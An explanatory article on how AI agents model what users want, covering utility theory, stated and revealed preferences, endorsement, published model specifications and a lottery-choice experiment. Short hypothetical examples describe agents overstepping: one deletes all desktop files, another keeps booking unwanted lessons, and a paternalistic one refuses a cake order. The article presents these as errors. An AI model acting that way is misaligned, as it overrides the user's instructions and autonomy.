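# How AI agents model what their users want, and how users can judge those models

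## What it means to model a person's preferences and to endorse the model

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks for someone, such as searching, filling in forms, sending messages and spending money. To do this well, it needs a model of what the person wants, because nobody can spell out every wish in advance and few people want an agent that stops to ask about each one. Economists have worked on modeling preferences since the early twentieth century, and computer scientists now build such models into shopping assistants, recommender systems and chatbots. The builder has to make the model match the person's preferences, and the person has to decide whether to let an agent act on it, often without ever seeing it.

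Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, describe a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent picks an itinerary with an extremely long layover. The traveller would have ruled it out if asked, but the instruction covered only price, and the ticket may well be non-refundable. Ellis and Huang treat this as a new form of the principal-agent problem, economists' name for the trouble that arises when one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal). In the familiar version, the agent has interests of its own, as a broker on commission does. Here the agent has no competing interests, and the flight goes wrong because the traveller did not state everything that mattered.

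### From the person to the purchase

The traveller's wishes lead to a purchase in three steps. The traveller supplies evidence, such as an instruction, a history of bookings or a complaint about an airport. The agent, or whoever built it, turns that evidence into a model of the traveller. The agent then uses the model to choose an action. The Alignment Forum's 2012 wiki entry *Preference* describes a similar sequence, from acquiring preferences through modelling and representing them to reasoning with them.

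The flight case assumes a traveller who has a view on layovers and fails to mention it, but many people have no view yet, so error can enter before they type anything. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that users often know too little to have complete preferences, so a clarifying question gets no useful answer until the agent has explained something or shown some examples. In the paper's test, an agent talks to a simulated shopper who learns in this way, then recommends products. None of five leading models got above 56% accuracy in five turns of conversation. The models could find the items but did little to help the shopper learn what they wanted. Because the simulated shopper follows a theory of how people learn, the accuracy figure may not carry over to real customers, though the argument about clarifying questions doesn't depend on it.

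An agent has to interpret what a user says and does before it can model what they want. A user who asks for the "cheapest" flight might care only about the fare, or might mean the cheapest flight that a reasonable person would take, and the agent cannot tell which from the words alone. Past choices need interpreting too. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a record of someone's choices can fit a person who pursues their preferences imperfectly just as well as a person who works to frustrate their own preferences. Nobody believes the second account, but neither the choices nor a general taste for simpler explanations rules it out. Every model of a person therefore rests on some assumption about how words or choices relate to wants, and the builder has to bring that assumption from outside the data.

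An agent with a good model of the traveller can still misread a timetable, or apply what it learned from weekend trips to a journey with a baby. Its action then affects the evidence about what the traveller wants. If the traveller cannot get a refund and takes the flight, the booking history will look like that of someone who accepts long layovers. The traveller's preferences may also change. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly where their initial preference was weak or uncertain.

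Each error has a different remedy. If something was left out, the agent needs to ask a better question. If it misread the traveller's preferences, it needs a different model, and if it botched the search, it needs to check more carefully before it pays. The traveller cannot tell from the bad ticket alone which of these went wrong.

### Four kinds of stand-in

A *utility function* is a rule that gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the person prefers. A route planner that scores routes by their minutes and tolls and recommends the one with the best score is using a utility function if its scores rank the routes as the driver would. For the traveller, the rule would weigh dollars of fare against hours of waiting.

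A *preference model* is any model that predicts which of several options a person would choose or rate highest. For example, a film service may use one to predict which of two titles a subscriber will pick. The model can be a utility function or a large neural network with no human-readable rules. It is called a *reward model* when developers train it on human comparisons or ratings and use its output to train an AI system. A reward model usually pools the judgements of many raters, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, so it may not fit any single user closely.

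A *satisfaction score* is a number, based on ratings, surveys or behaviour, that a company or researcher takes to show how content a user is. One example is the star rating a passenger gives after a taxi ride. Satisfaction scores differ from preferences because preferences are comparative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines them as subjective evaluations of one thing relative to another, and distinguishes them from concepts such as "good" that evaluate one thing at a time. A passenger who gives the taxi five stars might still have preferred to take the train.

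A *user profile* is a stored description of a person that a system consults when it acts for them. In chatbots it is usually called memory. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested shopping agents with one-line profiles such as "The user is on a tight budget". Anyone can read that sentence and judge whether it is true, which makes the profile *legible*. But it doesn't specify how the user weighs money against other things, such as how many dollars they would pay to avoid six hours in an airport. The agent has to guess, and the user cannot see the guess by reading the profile.

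Real systems mix these forms. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, lists reward vectors (sets of weights), embeddings (lists of numbers in which a neural network encodes a person's tastes) and plain-language prompts as ways to store preferences that users have stated outright. The same preference can therefore be stored as a sentence that the user could check in seconds or as several hundred numbers that nobody can interpret by reading them.

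Builders also need to know the model's role. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, distinguishes a model that acts *for* a person, which succeeds if the person feels well served, from one that stands in *as* the person, which succeeds if it matches what they would actually say or do. A personal agent does both, and the two goals can conflict. If the traveller habitually books bad connections, an agent that copies the habit matches their behaviour but serves them poorly.

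### What a utility number means

Utility functions have a mathematical footing that the other stand-ins lack. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem about preferences over lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives its four conditions, which come to this in plain words:

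- Completeness: faced with any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if they like the first at least as much as the second, and the second at least as much as the third, they like the first at least as much as the third.
- Continuity: if one lottery ranks between two others, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
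- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the person prefers.

If someone's preferences meet all four, then there is a utility function $u$ such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. For a lottery that yields outcome $x_i$ with probability $p_i$, that is

$$EU = \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$$

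the utility of each outcome weighted by its chance of happening.

If someone prefers flat A to flat B and flat B to flat C, we can assign 1 to A and 0 to C. B's number then depends on which gamble between A and C the person finds exactly as good as having B for certain. If it is a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, B gets 0.7. The choice of 1 and 0 is arbitrary. Multiplying every number by 100 and adding 50 gives the flats 150, 120 and 50, and leaves every comparison between gambles unchanged. Mathematicians describe such numbers as unique up to positive affine transformation, which means we can multiply them all by any positive constant and add any constant. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way.

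A utility of zero therefore does not mark indifference or harm, and an option with a utility of 20 is not twice as good as one with 10. Ratios between *differences* in utility do stay the same, so on both scales the step from C to B is seven thirds of the step from B to A. Adding two people's utilities requires a further assumption that puts them on a common scale. A user judging a model can learn nothing from a bare figure such as "layovers: 0.37" until the system compares it with something else, such as a sum of money.

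The theorem holds only under certain conditions, which people do not reliably meet. Some people cannot say whether they would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda, an example from the encyclopedia's entry on preferences, which violates completeness. Transitivity fails over small differences. Suppose 1,000 cups of coffee are lined up, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain finds every neighbouring pair equally good, yet clearly prefers the first cup to the last. A program can still fit a utility function to such a person's choices, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the function represents their preferences. How much this matters is still disputed. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) calls on AI researchers to take the weaknesses of utility maximisation seriously.

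Philosophers also disagree about what a utility function describes, even when it fits a person's preferences. Some think it measures something real in the person, such as strength of desire, while others think it only summarises their preferences. If utility is real and open to introspection, a person shown the model might be able to tell whether its weights match what they find in themselves. If it is only a summary, they have no inner quantity to compare the weights with and can only check the choices that follow from them. Checking choices is the safer method to design for, because it works on either view.

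### Stated and revealed preference

Evidence about a person's preferences comes in two main forms. A *stated preference* is what the person says they want, as in the traveller's instruction. A *revealed preference* is what their choices suggest they want. For example, ten years of bookings without an overnight stop suggest that a person prefers to avoid them. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the second idea in 1938, when he proposed defining preferences through choice and dropping mental states from the theory. Most economists did not go that far, but they kept the method of inferring preferences from choices, and much of machine learning adopted it.

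Ellis and Huang explain why neither written statements nor choices are in principle the better way to express preferences. People can make a statement as precise as they like, whereas a few choices are rarely enough to identify a preference. But people struggle to describe what they want, and their choices may carry information that they never manage to write down.

Choices also reflect people's beliefs and situations, not just what they want. If a traveller books a long layover without knowing it, because the website hid it, the booking doesn't show how they feel about layovers. The encyclopedia describes Erna, a dinner guest who declines the last apple in the bowl out of politeness but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. A system that logs her first choice will infer that she prefers no dessert to an apple. When statements and choices conflict, as with a person who asks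 for healthy recipes but orders pizza, somebody has to decide which preferences count, and there is no agreed answer.

The two forms can overlap. A user who ranks two chatbot answers is making a choice, but doing so deliberately to instruct the system. *PRISM-X* (2026), a set of experiments on personalised chatbots, instead classes ratings and written instructions as active methods, and learning from a person's full chat history as passive. This distinction may matter more for endorsement, because people know what they have actively supplied.

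### What endorsement requires

A user can be content with an agent without knowing what its model of them contains. *Endorsement* requires more than contentment. It is a person's approval of a model of them, given with an adequate understanding of what the model contains, what it does and where it fails. Three other attitudes resemble endorsement.

The traveller may give an agent permission to read old bookings without knowing what it will conclude from them. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), people rated individual inferences that a chatbot had made about them, with separate ratings for accuracy, usefulness, intrusiveness and comfort, among other things. They also answered separate questions about their comfort with particular uses of the inferences, such as better conversations and advertising. Someone could therefore report that an inference was correct and that they wanted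 the chatbot to have it, but that they objected to advertisers seeing it, which a single "I agree" button cannot record. People may also misjudge how much they disclose. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots over repeated sessions, participants with and without personalisation reported similar levels of intimacy, but those using the personalised versions appeared from the logs to disclose things about themselves more often, most consistently in the version with memory. The paper presents this finding cautiously, and the researchers have yet to analyse how sensitive the disclosures were.

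Being satisfied with the results is also different from endorsing the model. If the cheapest flight had happened to be direct, the traveller would have been delighted, but the model would still have contained nothing about layovers and could have failed on the next trip. *PRISM-X* likewise covers usefulness, control and comfort in three separate questions.

A user may rightly trust the company that provides an agent even if the agent's model of them is poor, or distrust the company even if the model is good. Participants in Fell's study helped to design agents for decisions about home energy. They mostly liked the idea of being represented, but some doubted agents that a self-interested party such as an energy supplier might offer.

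Endorsement in the fuller sense has three conditions.

The person can understand the model, meaning that they can tell, in ordinary cases, what the agent would do and which belief about them would lead it to do so. This does not require reading a neural network's parameters.

To endorse a model of their preferences, a person must be able to change it, and the change must alter what the agent does. If the model is fixed, they can only accept or reject it. *Tailored to you* recommends that users be able to find and redact what they have shared. That gives them some of this control, but deleting a fact doesn't correct a model that has the right facts and weighs them wrongly.

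To endorse a model, a person must know where it fails. This is the hardest condition to meet, because inspecting the model will not reveal its failures. Somebody has to test it and pass on the results. Fell concedes that his design process could not show participants where the testing stopped. Most of them left the interview having seen answers that fitted them well, because they could refine the agent whenever an answer did not.

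This is a working definition, and others may reasonably reject it. Kanwal and Tran apply reflective endorsement to how a person's values develop under a system's influence, which they think the person should continue to endorse. A model could pass all three conditions and later, by steering what its user sees, change the standards by which the user approved it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would hold agents to agreed norms for their role, such as those of a good assistant, which would make one user's approval of a preference model at most part of what matters. Requiring adequate understanding may also seem too strict, since people let accountants and doctors act for them with very little understanding of how they work, and nobody thinks this improper. But accountants and doctors are subject to licensing, liability and professional bodies, and where an agent has nothing comparable, the user has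 to do more of the checking. How much understanding is "adequate" should also depend on the stakes. A loose grasp is enough for an agent that picks a playlist, but not for one that can spend the rent on a non-refundable ticket.

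## Deciding what the model should represent

Whoever builds a model of a person has to decide what it should match before anyone can judge whether it is accurate. For example, an agent might order dinner for a man who asks for healthy recipes and buys pizza three nights a week. Pizza is the right order if the model should predict his choices but a mistake if it should follow his instructions, and more data about him won't show which goal the builder should choose.

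Builders can design an agent to model any of four main things: what users choose, what they say they want, what they would approve of on reflection, or what is good for them. For many tasks, such as reordering printer paper, all four agree, so the agent doesn't need to distinguish them. They are more likely to differ when the agent orders dinner.

### Four candidate targets

The case for matching *choices* is that people live with the consequences of them. The man pays for the pizza and eats it, whereas a survey answer has no consequences for him and he may give it to please whoever asked. Choices can also be recorded without asking people anything. But they are a poor target when people do things they would rather not do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips.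 The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that the host will move it somewhere else. If the bowl had held salad, the guest might have welcomed the refill, but the host would have seen the same nearly empty bowl.

Matching what people *say* leaves them in charge. A user who gave an instruction knows what to change when the result disappoints. Users can also give instructions for situations they have never faced, such as a first flight with a baby, where the agent has no past choices to learn from. But an agent can follow an instruction literally and still not do what the user meant. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files.

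What a person would approve *on reflection* is, roughly, what they would want after thinking it over with the relevant facts in front of them. This standard is attractive because it can resolve the conflict between the recipes and the pizza by the man's own values. He might decide that he enjoys Friday's pizza but orders the other two because he is too tired to cook. However, nobody can observe this judgement until he makes it, so the agent has to predict it, and a wrong prediction is hard to correct. Suppose an agent concludes that its user would, on reflection, rather learn Spanish than watch football, and keeps booking lessons during matches. When the user complains, a builder who trusts the prediction too much can dismiss the complaint as something the user hasn't thought through.

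The fourth target is what is *good* for the person, whether or not they want it. The best argument for it is that wants can have bad origins. Kanwal and Tran point to health policy, which treats the desire to smoke as partly a product of addiction and misinformation, and to feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal conditions shape what people want from work and care. If a woman asks for help with a modest career plan because she has only ever seen men promoted, an agent that simply does as she asks may help keep her where she is. The danger is paternalism. An agent that refuses to order a birthday cake because its user has diabetes may be wrong about who will eat it, and even if it is right, it is overriding an adult's request.

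### When use rises and users lose

The chips example suggests that a well-meaning host can be wrong, but not how often or how badly. Kleinberg and colleagues work this out in a mathematical model of online platforms. They assume that the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so greed cannot explain the result.

In the model, a person looks at a stream of posts or videos, one at a time. Two selves share control of the person. The deliberate self looks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. The paper calls them system 2 and system 1. A session then runs as follows:

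1. Each item gives the deliberate self a value of $\bar v$ on average, and costs it $W$, the value of whatever else the person could be doing.
2. After each item there is a probability $q$ that the deliberate self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but they still cost $W$.
3. After each item there is also a probability $p$ that the item appeals to the impulsive self. If it does, the person moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the *moreishness* of the content.
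4. The deliberate self can end the session only after an item that does not appeal to the impulsive self.

The session therefore has two phases. The first lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and the deliberate self gains $\bar v - W$ from each. The second lasts $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and the deliberate self loses $W$ on each. Expected utility $S$ and expected session length $T$ are

$$E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p} \qquad\qquad E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

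If the first expression is negative, the deliberate self never opens the app, so both figures are zero. The moreishness term appears in both formulas with opposite signs, so it lengthens the session and lowers the utility.

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, let $W = 1$, $\bar v = 1.5$ and $q = 0.9$, and suppose the platform makes its content steadily more moreish while changing nothing else.

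| Moreishness $p$ | Items viewed | Utility to the deliberate self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The platform can observe the middle column but not the last one. It sees use rise by half, then fall to zero when the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey", and they prove that in this case the level of moreishness that maximises use always leaves the user with a utility of zero.

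Now suppose the content isn't moreish at all ($p = 0$) and the platform instead raises $q$, so that the deliberate self stays interested for longer. When the average session reaches 14 items, the user's utility is 7. A platform that knows only that its sessions average 14 items can't tell whether its users' utility is 7 or 1.

Moreish content can also be good for the user. In a third version of the model, content that appeals to the impulsive self is also somewhat better for the deliberate one. If $\bar v$ rises by 0.4 as $p$ goes from 0 to 1, utility climbs from 5 to a peak of 6 at $p = 0.5$, then falls to zero at about $p = 0.9$, where sessions are longest, at between 18 and 19 items. Use is therefore a good guide to utility over only part of the range.

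An agent that works for the user isn't automatically better than a platform at working out what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues mention a browser plug-in that re-ranks a platform's content on the user's behalf. If the plug-in learns only from what the user does on the platform, it too will end up promoting whatever keeps them there, so it needs some other kind of evidence.

Kleinberg and colleagues' model is theoretical and relies on simplifying assumptions, for instance that items are independent of one another and that users can accurately estimate what a visit will be worth to them. The assumption that matters most for choosing a target is that the deliberate self's preferences are the person's *actual* preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues adopt this as a perspective and do not argue for it at length. Someone who spends Sunday watching a whole series and regrets it on Monday might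 be wrong to regret it, so a builder who sides with the deliberate self needs a reason for doing so.

### Wanting to want something

The best-known reason comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. His 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, or desires about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want a cigarette. Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. He thought that having such volitions is what makes someone a person.

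Frankfurt compared two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates being addicted and struggles against it, while the other is glad of it and would try to renew the craving if it faded. Both take the drug, but the unwilling addict acts on a desire that is in one sense not his own, because he has sided against it. Much of the later discussion of people "endorsing" or "identifying with" their wants goes back to Frankfurt's essay.

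The example shows that two people with identical records of behaviour sometimes should get different help. A model that stores only how strongly the man is drawn to pizza leaves out whether he minds being drawn to it. He can usually answer that question if someone asks.

The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is only another desire, and that calling it higher doesn't give it authority. The man's wish to stop wanting pizza might come from a considered view of his health, or from an advertisement that made him ashamed of his body. A second-order desire is good evidence of what a person would approve on reflection, but a builder should still ask what caused it.

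### The case against preferences as the target

Choices, statements and second-order desires are all kinds of preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI developers should stop treating preferences as the basic target. Three parts of their argument apply to an agent with one user.

The first is that values may be *incommensurable*, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale. Suppose someone must choose between a job abroad and living near an ageing parent. They may find that neither option is better, but that the two aren't equally good either. A utility function has to rank one above the other or rank them equally. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representations that can leave a pair unranked, such as several numbers for each option, or a range. They would keep ordinary reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another, which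 probably include weighing a flight's layover time against its fare.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that behavioural data rarely distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty. A traveller who picks Lisbon over Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, like both equally, know too little about either, or find them impossible to compare. Philosophers have a partial test, which is to make one option slightly better, for example by taking ten dollars off the Barcelona fare. If the traveller valued the two cities exactly the same, the discount should settle the choice. If they still can't decide, they are either unsure or unable to compare the cities, and the agent has to ask which.

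The second argument is that preferences omit reasons. Two people might both choose trains over planes, one because they fear flying and the other to reduce emissions. They rank the options the same way, but if the railway goes on strike, the first will happily drive and the second may stay at home. A model can predict this difference if it stores their reasons, but not if it stores only "prefers trains". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so an agent should learn the concepts people use to evaluate things and treat preferences as the result.

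Their third argument is that preferences change over time and differ between contexts, which makes it unclear what matching them would mean. They conclude that a general-purpose assistant should aim to meet the standards for being a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate and agree on them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present these arguments as a critical review and a research agenda, and say they are not offering a decisive argument for any one thesis.

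Somebody has to choose the standards too. To settle whose judgements count, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues turn to contractualism, the view that the right rules are those that people could agree to live under. That is reasonable for rules that affect many people but strange for a holiday, because if the airline, the hotel and the company behind the agent all have a say in what counts as good service, the traveller is only one of several parties shaping their own trip. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* adds that the norms of a role can be incommensurable. A good assistant is both frank and discreet, for example, and the role does not always determine which should take priority.

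This reply is a strong argument against replacing a model of the person with standards, because an agent can't learn from a travel agents' code of conduct how much this traveller would pay to avoid six hours in an airport. It is a much weaker argument against using standards to limit what an agent may do with its model. People who disagree about layovers can agree that an agent should disclose commissions and ask before it buys a non-refundable ticket. A personal agent needs both a model of its user and standards for its conduct. The builder should keep the two separate, because the user is the authority on their own preferences but not the only authority on how the agent should behave.

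### Preferences that form while people answer

All of this assumes that people have preferences before anyone asks about them, which psychologists have long doubted. According to the theory of *constructed preferences*, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic did much to develop, people often form a preference when asked, based on whatever the question brings to mind, rather than consulting a stable ranking.

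Kanwal and Tran conclude from a review of the evidence that asking people about a preference influences how it forms. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people viewed a medical treatment more favourably when they read how many patients survive than when they read how many die, although the probabilities were identical. People's answers also differ depending on whether the researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them, and survey answers shift with the wording and order of the questions.

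If this theory is right, two careful builders could question the same person by different methods and get different models, with no fact about the person to show which is correct. But the experiments show only that some preferences change with the question. Someone with a nut allergy, for example, does not decide afresh each time whether they want peanuts. The risk of conflicting models is greatest for unfamiliar choices, which are also where an agent that helps people form their preferences would be most useful.

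Kanwal and Tran propose that designers stop treating preferences as a fixed target and treat them as something that changes through interaction with the system. They call this *Constructive Alignment*. Preferences, in their account, come in four layers: short-term wants, goals that serve as means to an end, longer commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. The man's pizza belongs to the first layer and his diet perhaps to the third. At each step $t$, the next state of the world $x$, of the person's preferences $\theta$ and of their beliefs $b$ depends on the present state and on what the system does:

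$$(x_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) \sim P(\cdot \mid x_t, \theta_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)$$

Here $a$ is the agent's action, such as suggesting a restaurant, and $m$ is the design of the interaction, such as the order in which the app lists the options. Kanwal and Tran separate the two because the agent's learned behaviour determines $a$, while designers and institutions determine $m$.

The system should then try to improve the person's wellbeing over the whole course of events, within limits on how it may change them. One limit is *inner coherence*, which restricts how much conflict between the layers the system may cause. Kanwal and Tran add up a measure of disagreement $D$ over time, with a discount factor $\gamma$ that can give less weight to distant conflict, and require the total to stay below a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

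$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t D(\theta_t, s_t) \le \varepsilon$$

where $s_t$ is the situation in which the person is deciding. An agent that tempted the man with pizza every evening would soon use up its allowance. Another limit is *reflective endorsement*, which requires that the person, looking back at time $T$ with the preferences they have by then, should not be too dissatisfied with how things went.

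One weakness of reflective endorsement is that an agent that gradually talked the man out of caring about his health might earn his warm approval at the end of the year. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the verdict depends on the date chosen, and they also want protection against manipulation and false beliefs. But protecting against manipulation requires deciding which influences are acceptable, which brings back the problem of who sets the standards. Their formal model is also a sketch, since nobody can observe $\theta$ directly and the builder still has to find a way to measure $D$.

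The proposal does highlight a choice that builders often make without noticing, namely which moment's preferences a system should favour. Kanwal and Tran describe earlier work by Carroll and colleagues, who found that each common training method favours a particular moment. Learning from demonstrations favours what people wanted at the start, learning from ratings favours what they think afterwards, and recommender systems tend to favour what engages them right now. Carroll and colleagues also considered a very cautious rule, under which a system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every preference the person might come to have. Kanwal and Tran expect that this rule would often recommend doing nothing.

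### What two AI companies tell their models to infer

The companies that make general-purpose assistants have had to pick targets too, and two of them have published what they picked. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* sets out the values and conduct that the company wants from its Claude models. Anthropic published it in January 2026. It lists five things for Claude to consider when someone gives it a task:

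- *Immediate desires* are what the person is asking for, read neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who wants "a word that means happy" may like several suggestions, but someone who wants their essay to flow better probably doesn't want new content.
- *Final goals* are the purposes behind the request. A user who asks for help with one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though not necessarily fix them.
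- *Background desiderata* are standards that the person might not mention even if asked about their goals, such as keeping to the programming language they are already using.
- *Autonomy* is the user's right to decide matters within their own life and purview. Claude may object to the way a user wants a bug fixed, but should then try to fix it that way.
- *Wellbeing* means giving weight to the user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. If a user says that their boss will fire them unless the code works, Claude might consider whether to address the stress.

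Anthropic also says that Claude should not assume too much about what users "really" want, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. The constitution treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, a test close to Frankfurt's idea. A user who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the test gives a different result if they have said they want to improve their skills.

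OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a user's instructions below those of OpenAI and the developer who built the product, but above default guidelines. The assistant should respect both the wording of an instruction and the intent behind it, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. In an account of an earlier version, OpenAI says the assistant has a duty to understand the user's goals and a duty not to steer users with an agenda. Hints in the context or the user's history can override guidelines, so a model asked to talk like a realistic pirate may swear without explicit permission. However, OpenAI promises that personalisation in ChatGPT and its other consumer products will never override anything above the guideline level, which limits how far a system's inferences about a user can change its behaviour.

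One of those firmer rules, on supporting people's ties to the wider world, is meant for the user's good. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it was added in the October 2025 revision at the highest level of authority, so users cannot switch it off. It discourages language that could add to a user's isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, even if the user regards it as a companion. A month earlier, OpenAI had added a rule that agents should act only within a scope agreed with the user, explicitly or implicitly, covering permitted actions, subgoals and costs. The changes listed for December 2025 and August 2026 mainly concern teenagers, false premises and the model's own limits, and none concern how the assistant should read an adult's intent.

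Both companies start from what the user says, adjust for what the user probably means, and set some limits to protect the user's wellbeing. Anthropic leaves more of the weighing to the model's judgement, which can adapt to unusual cases but is harder for users to predict. Both documents describe intended behaviour, and both companies concede that their models do not always follow it.

They also show who sets an assistant's standards in practice. OpenAI says that public input, gathered through what it calls a collective alignment process, informed some of its changes in September 2025. This is a step towards the negotiated standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want, but the company still decides what to include.

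### Questions to answer before collecting data

A builder who puts off these decisions usually ends up with whichever target is easiest to measure, as the platform in Kleinberg and colleagues' model does with session length. It is better to answer the following questions in writing before there are any results to defend.

1. Which of the four targets should the model match, and for which decisions? An agent might follow past choices for groceries and explicit instructions for anything that costs more than $100.
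2. In which cases do we expect the targets to conflict for our users, and which one wins? "He asks for salad and orders pizza" is specific enough to answer. "We balance the user's interests" is not.
3. Whose preferences count when they change: those of the user before the agent acts, during the interaction or afterwards? If afterwards, how long afterwards?
4. What will the model record when the user has no preference yet, is unsure, or cannot compare the options? If the only possible entry is a number, the model will hide all three.
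5. Will it store the user's reasons as well as their rankings?
6. When may the agent act on its own view of what is good for the user, against an instruction, and what must it tell them when it does?
7. Which rules bind the agent whatever its user prefers, who chose them, and where can the user read them?
8. How much may the agent change what its user wants, and what would we measure to find out whether it has?
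9. What result would convince us that we had picked the wrong target? For the dinner agent, it might be that the man accepts every order and, when asked a month later, wishes he hadn't.

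## Collecting evidence by asking people or watching them choose

A builder who has decided what the model should match still has to find out about the person it will represent. Suppose someone asks an agent for hiking boots, an example that Saracay and colleagues use. The agent could learn what they want in four ways:

- It could work from written instructions, such as "waterproof, size 9, under $150". These take the hiker a minute to type and cover only what came to mind.
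- It could study past choices in the hiker's order history. This costs them some privacy but no time, and it is little help if they have only ever bought trainers.
- It could ask clarifying questions, such as whether the hiker wants deep lugs (the ridges on the sole). Each question uses up some patience, and a hiker who has never heard of lugs can't answer this one.
- It could show examples and explain them, perhaps with two pairs of boots and a note on which terrain each sole suits. The hiker has more to read, and the agent's choice of examples may shape what they end up wanting.

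Ellis and Huang compared instructions with past choices in an experiment with real people and real money. The evidence on questions and examples comes mostly from simulated users and is weaker.

### Thirteen choices against a written prompt

Ellis and Huang recruited adults in the US online between February and April 2026. They left out six people whose prompts contained nothing useful (one had written only "select A") and 23 who had pasted text into the prompt, since they wanted prompts that people had written themselves. The remaining 267 subjects went through four steps:

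1. They chose between two lotteries, 13 times over. The screen showed each lottery's average payment, its variability, and its best and worst outcomes.
2. They wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose lotteries for them. They had to spend at least a minute on this page and could look back at their 13 choices.
3. They decided whether an agent acting for them should go by their choices or by their prompt.
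4. They made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would use these to score the agents.

Each subject's bonus depended on either their own new choices or an agent's, chosen at random, so subjects had a reason to take every step seriously.

Ellis and Huang then gave Claude Opus 4.5 different information about each subject and had it predict that person's new choices. They call the share of correct predictions the *match rate*.

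| What the agent had to go on | Average match rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the subject | 65% |
| The subject's choices on two easy pairs | 68% |
| The subject's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the subject's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The gap between choices and prompts is unlikely to be chance, but it is small. Three percentage points of 13 questions is less than half a question per person. An agent given no information about the subject scored 65%. Adding the prompt raised that to 71%, and adding the choices instead raised it to 74%. A perfect score isn't realistic, because people don't always choose the same way twice. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same 13 choices, reached 75%, so the language model did no better than an existing method.

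Knowing two choices between lotteries helped the agent as much as a prompt did, provided the choices were hard, meaning the two lotteries in each pair paid similar amounts on average. When the choices were easy, because one lottery was plainly better or paid far more on average, knowing two of them got the agent only to 68%. Further choices helped less and less.

Information theory explains why the easy pairs were worth so little. If a model already expects a certain answer to a two-way question with probability $p$, hearing the answer can convey at most

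$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, where one bit is what you learn from the toss of a fair coin. The agent with all 13 choices was right about 99% of the easy pairs and 69% of the hard ones. If we treat those rates as its confidence, an easy answer carries at most 0.08 bits and a hard one at most 0.89. Picking each question by how much its answer would add is known as *active elicitation*. It has a trap, because some answers are hard to predict only because the person is indifferent or not paying attention. A program that simply looks for the most uncertain question will spend its budget on those.

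### Why the prompts fell short

The prompts that Claude wrote from people's choices did almost as well as the choices themselves, so text can hold nearly all of the useful information in those choices. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, while the subjects' own averaged 239. The words "highest" and "chance" were five times as frequent in the subjects' prompts as in Claude's, and "expected" and "value" were seven times as frequent in Claude's.

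Ellis and Huang conclude that people have difficulty putting their preferences into words. But some subjects may not have tried very hard, since they were writing for a small bonus and could move on after a minute. The match rates don't show whether they lacked skill or effort. The results also depend on which model writes the prompts. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the prompts it wrote did no better than people's own. When GPT-5.4 worked from Claude's prompts, its match rate was 74%.

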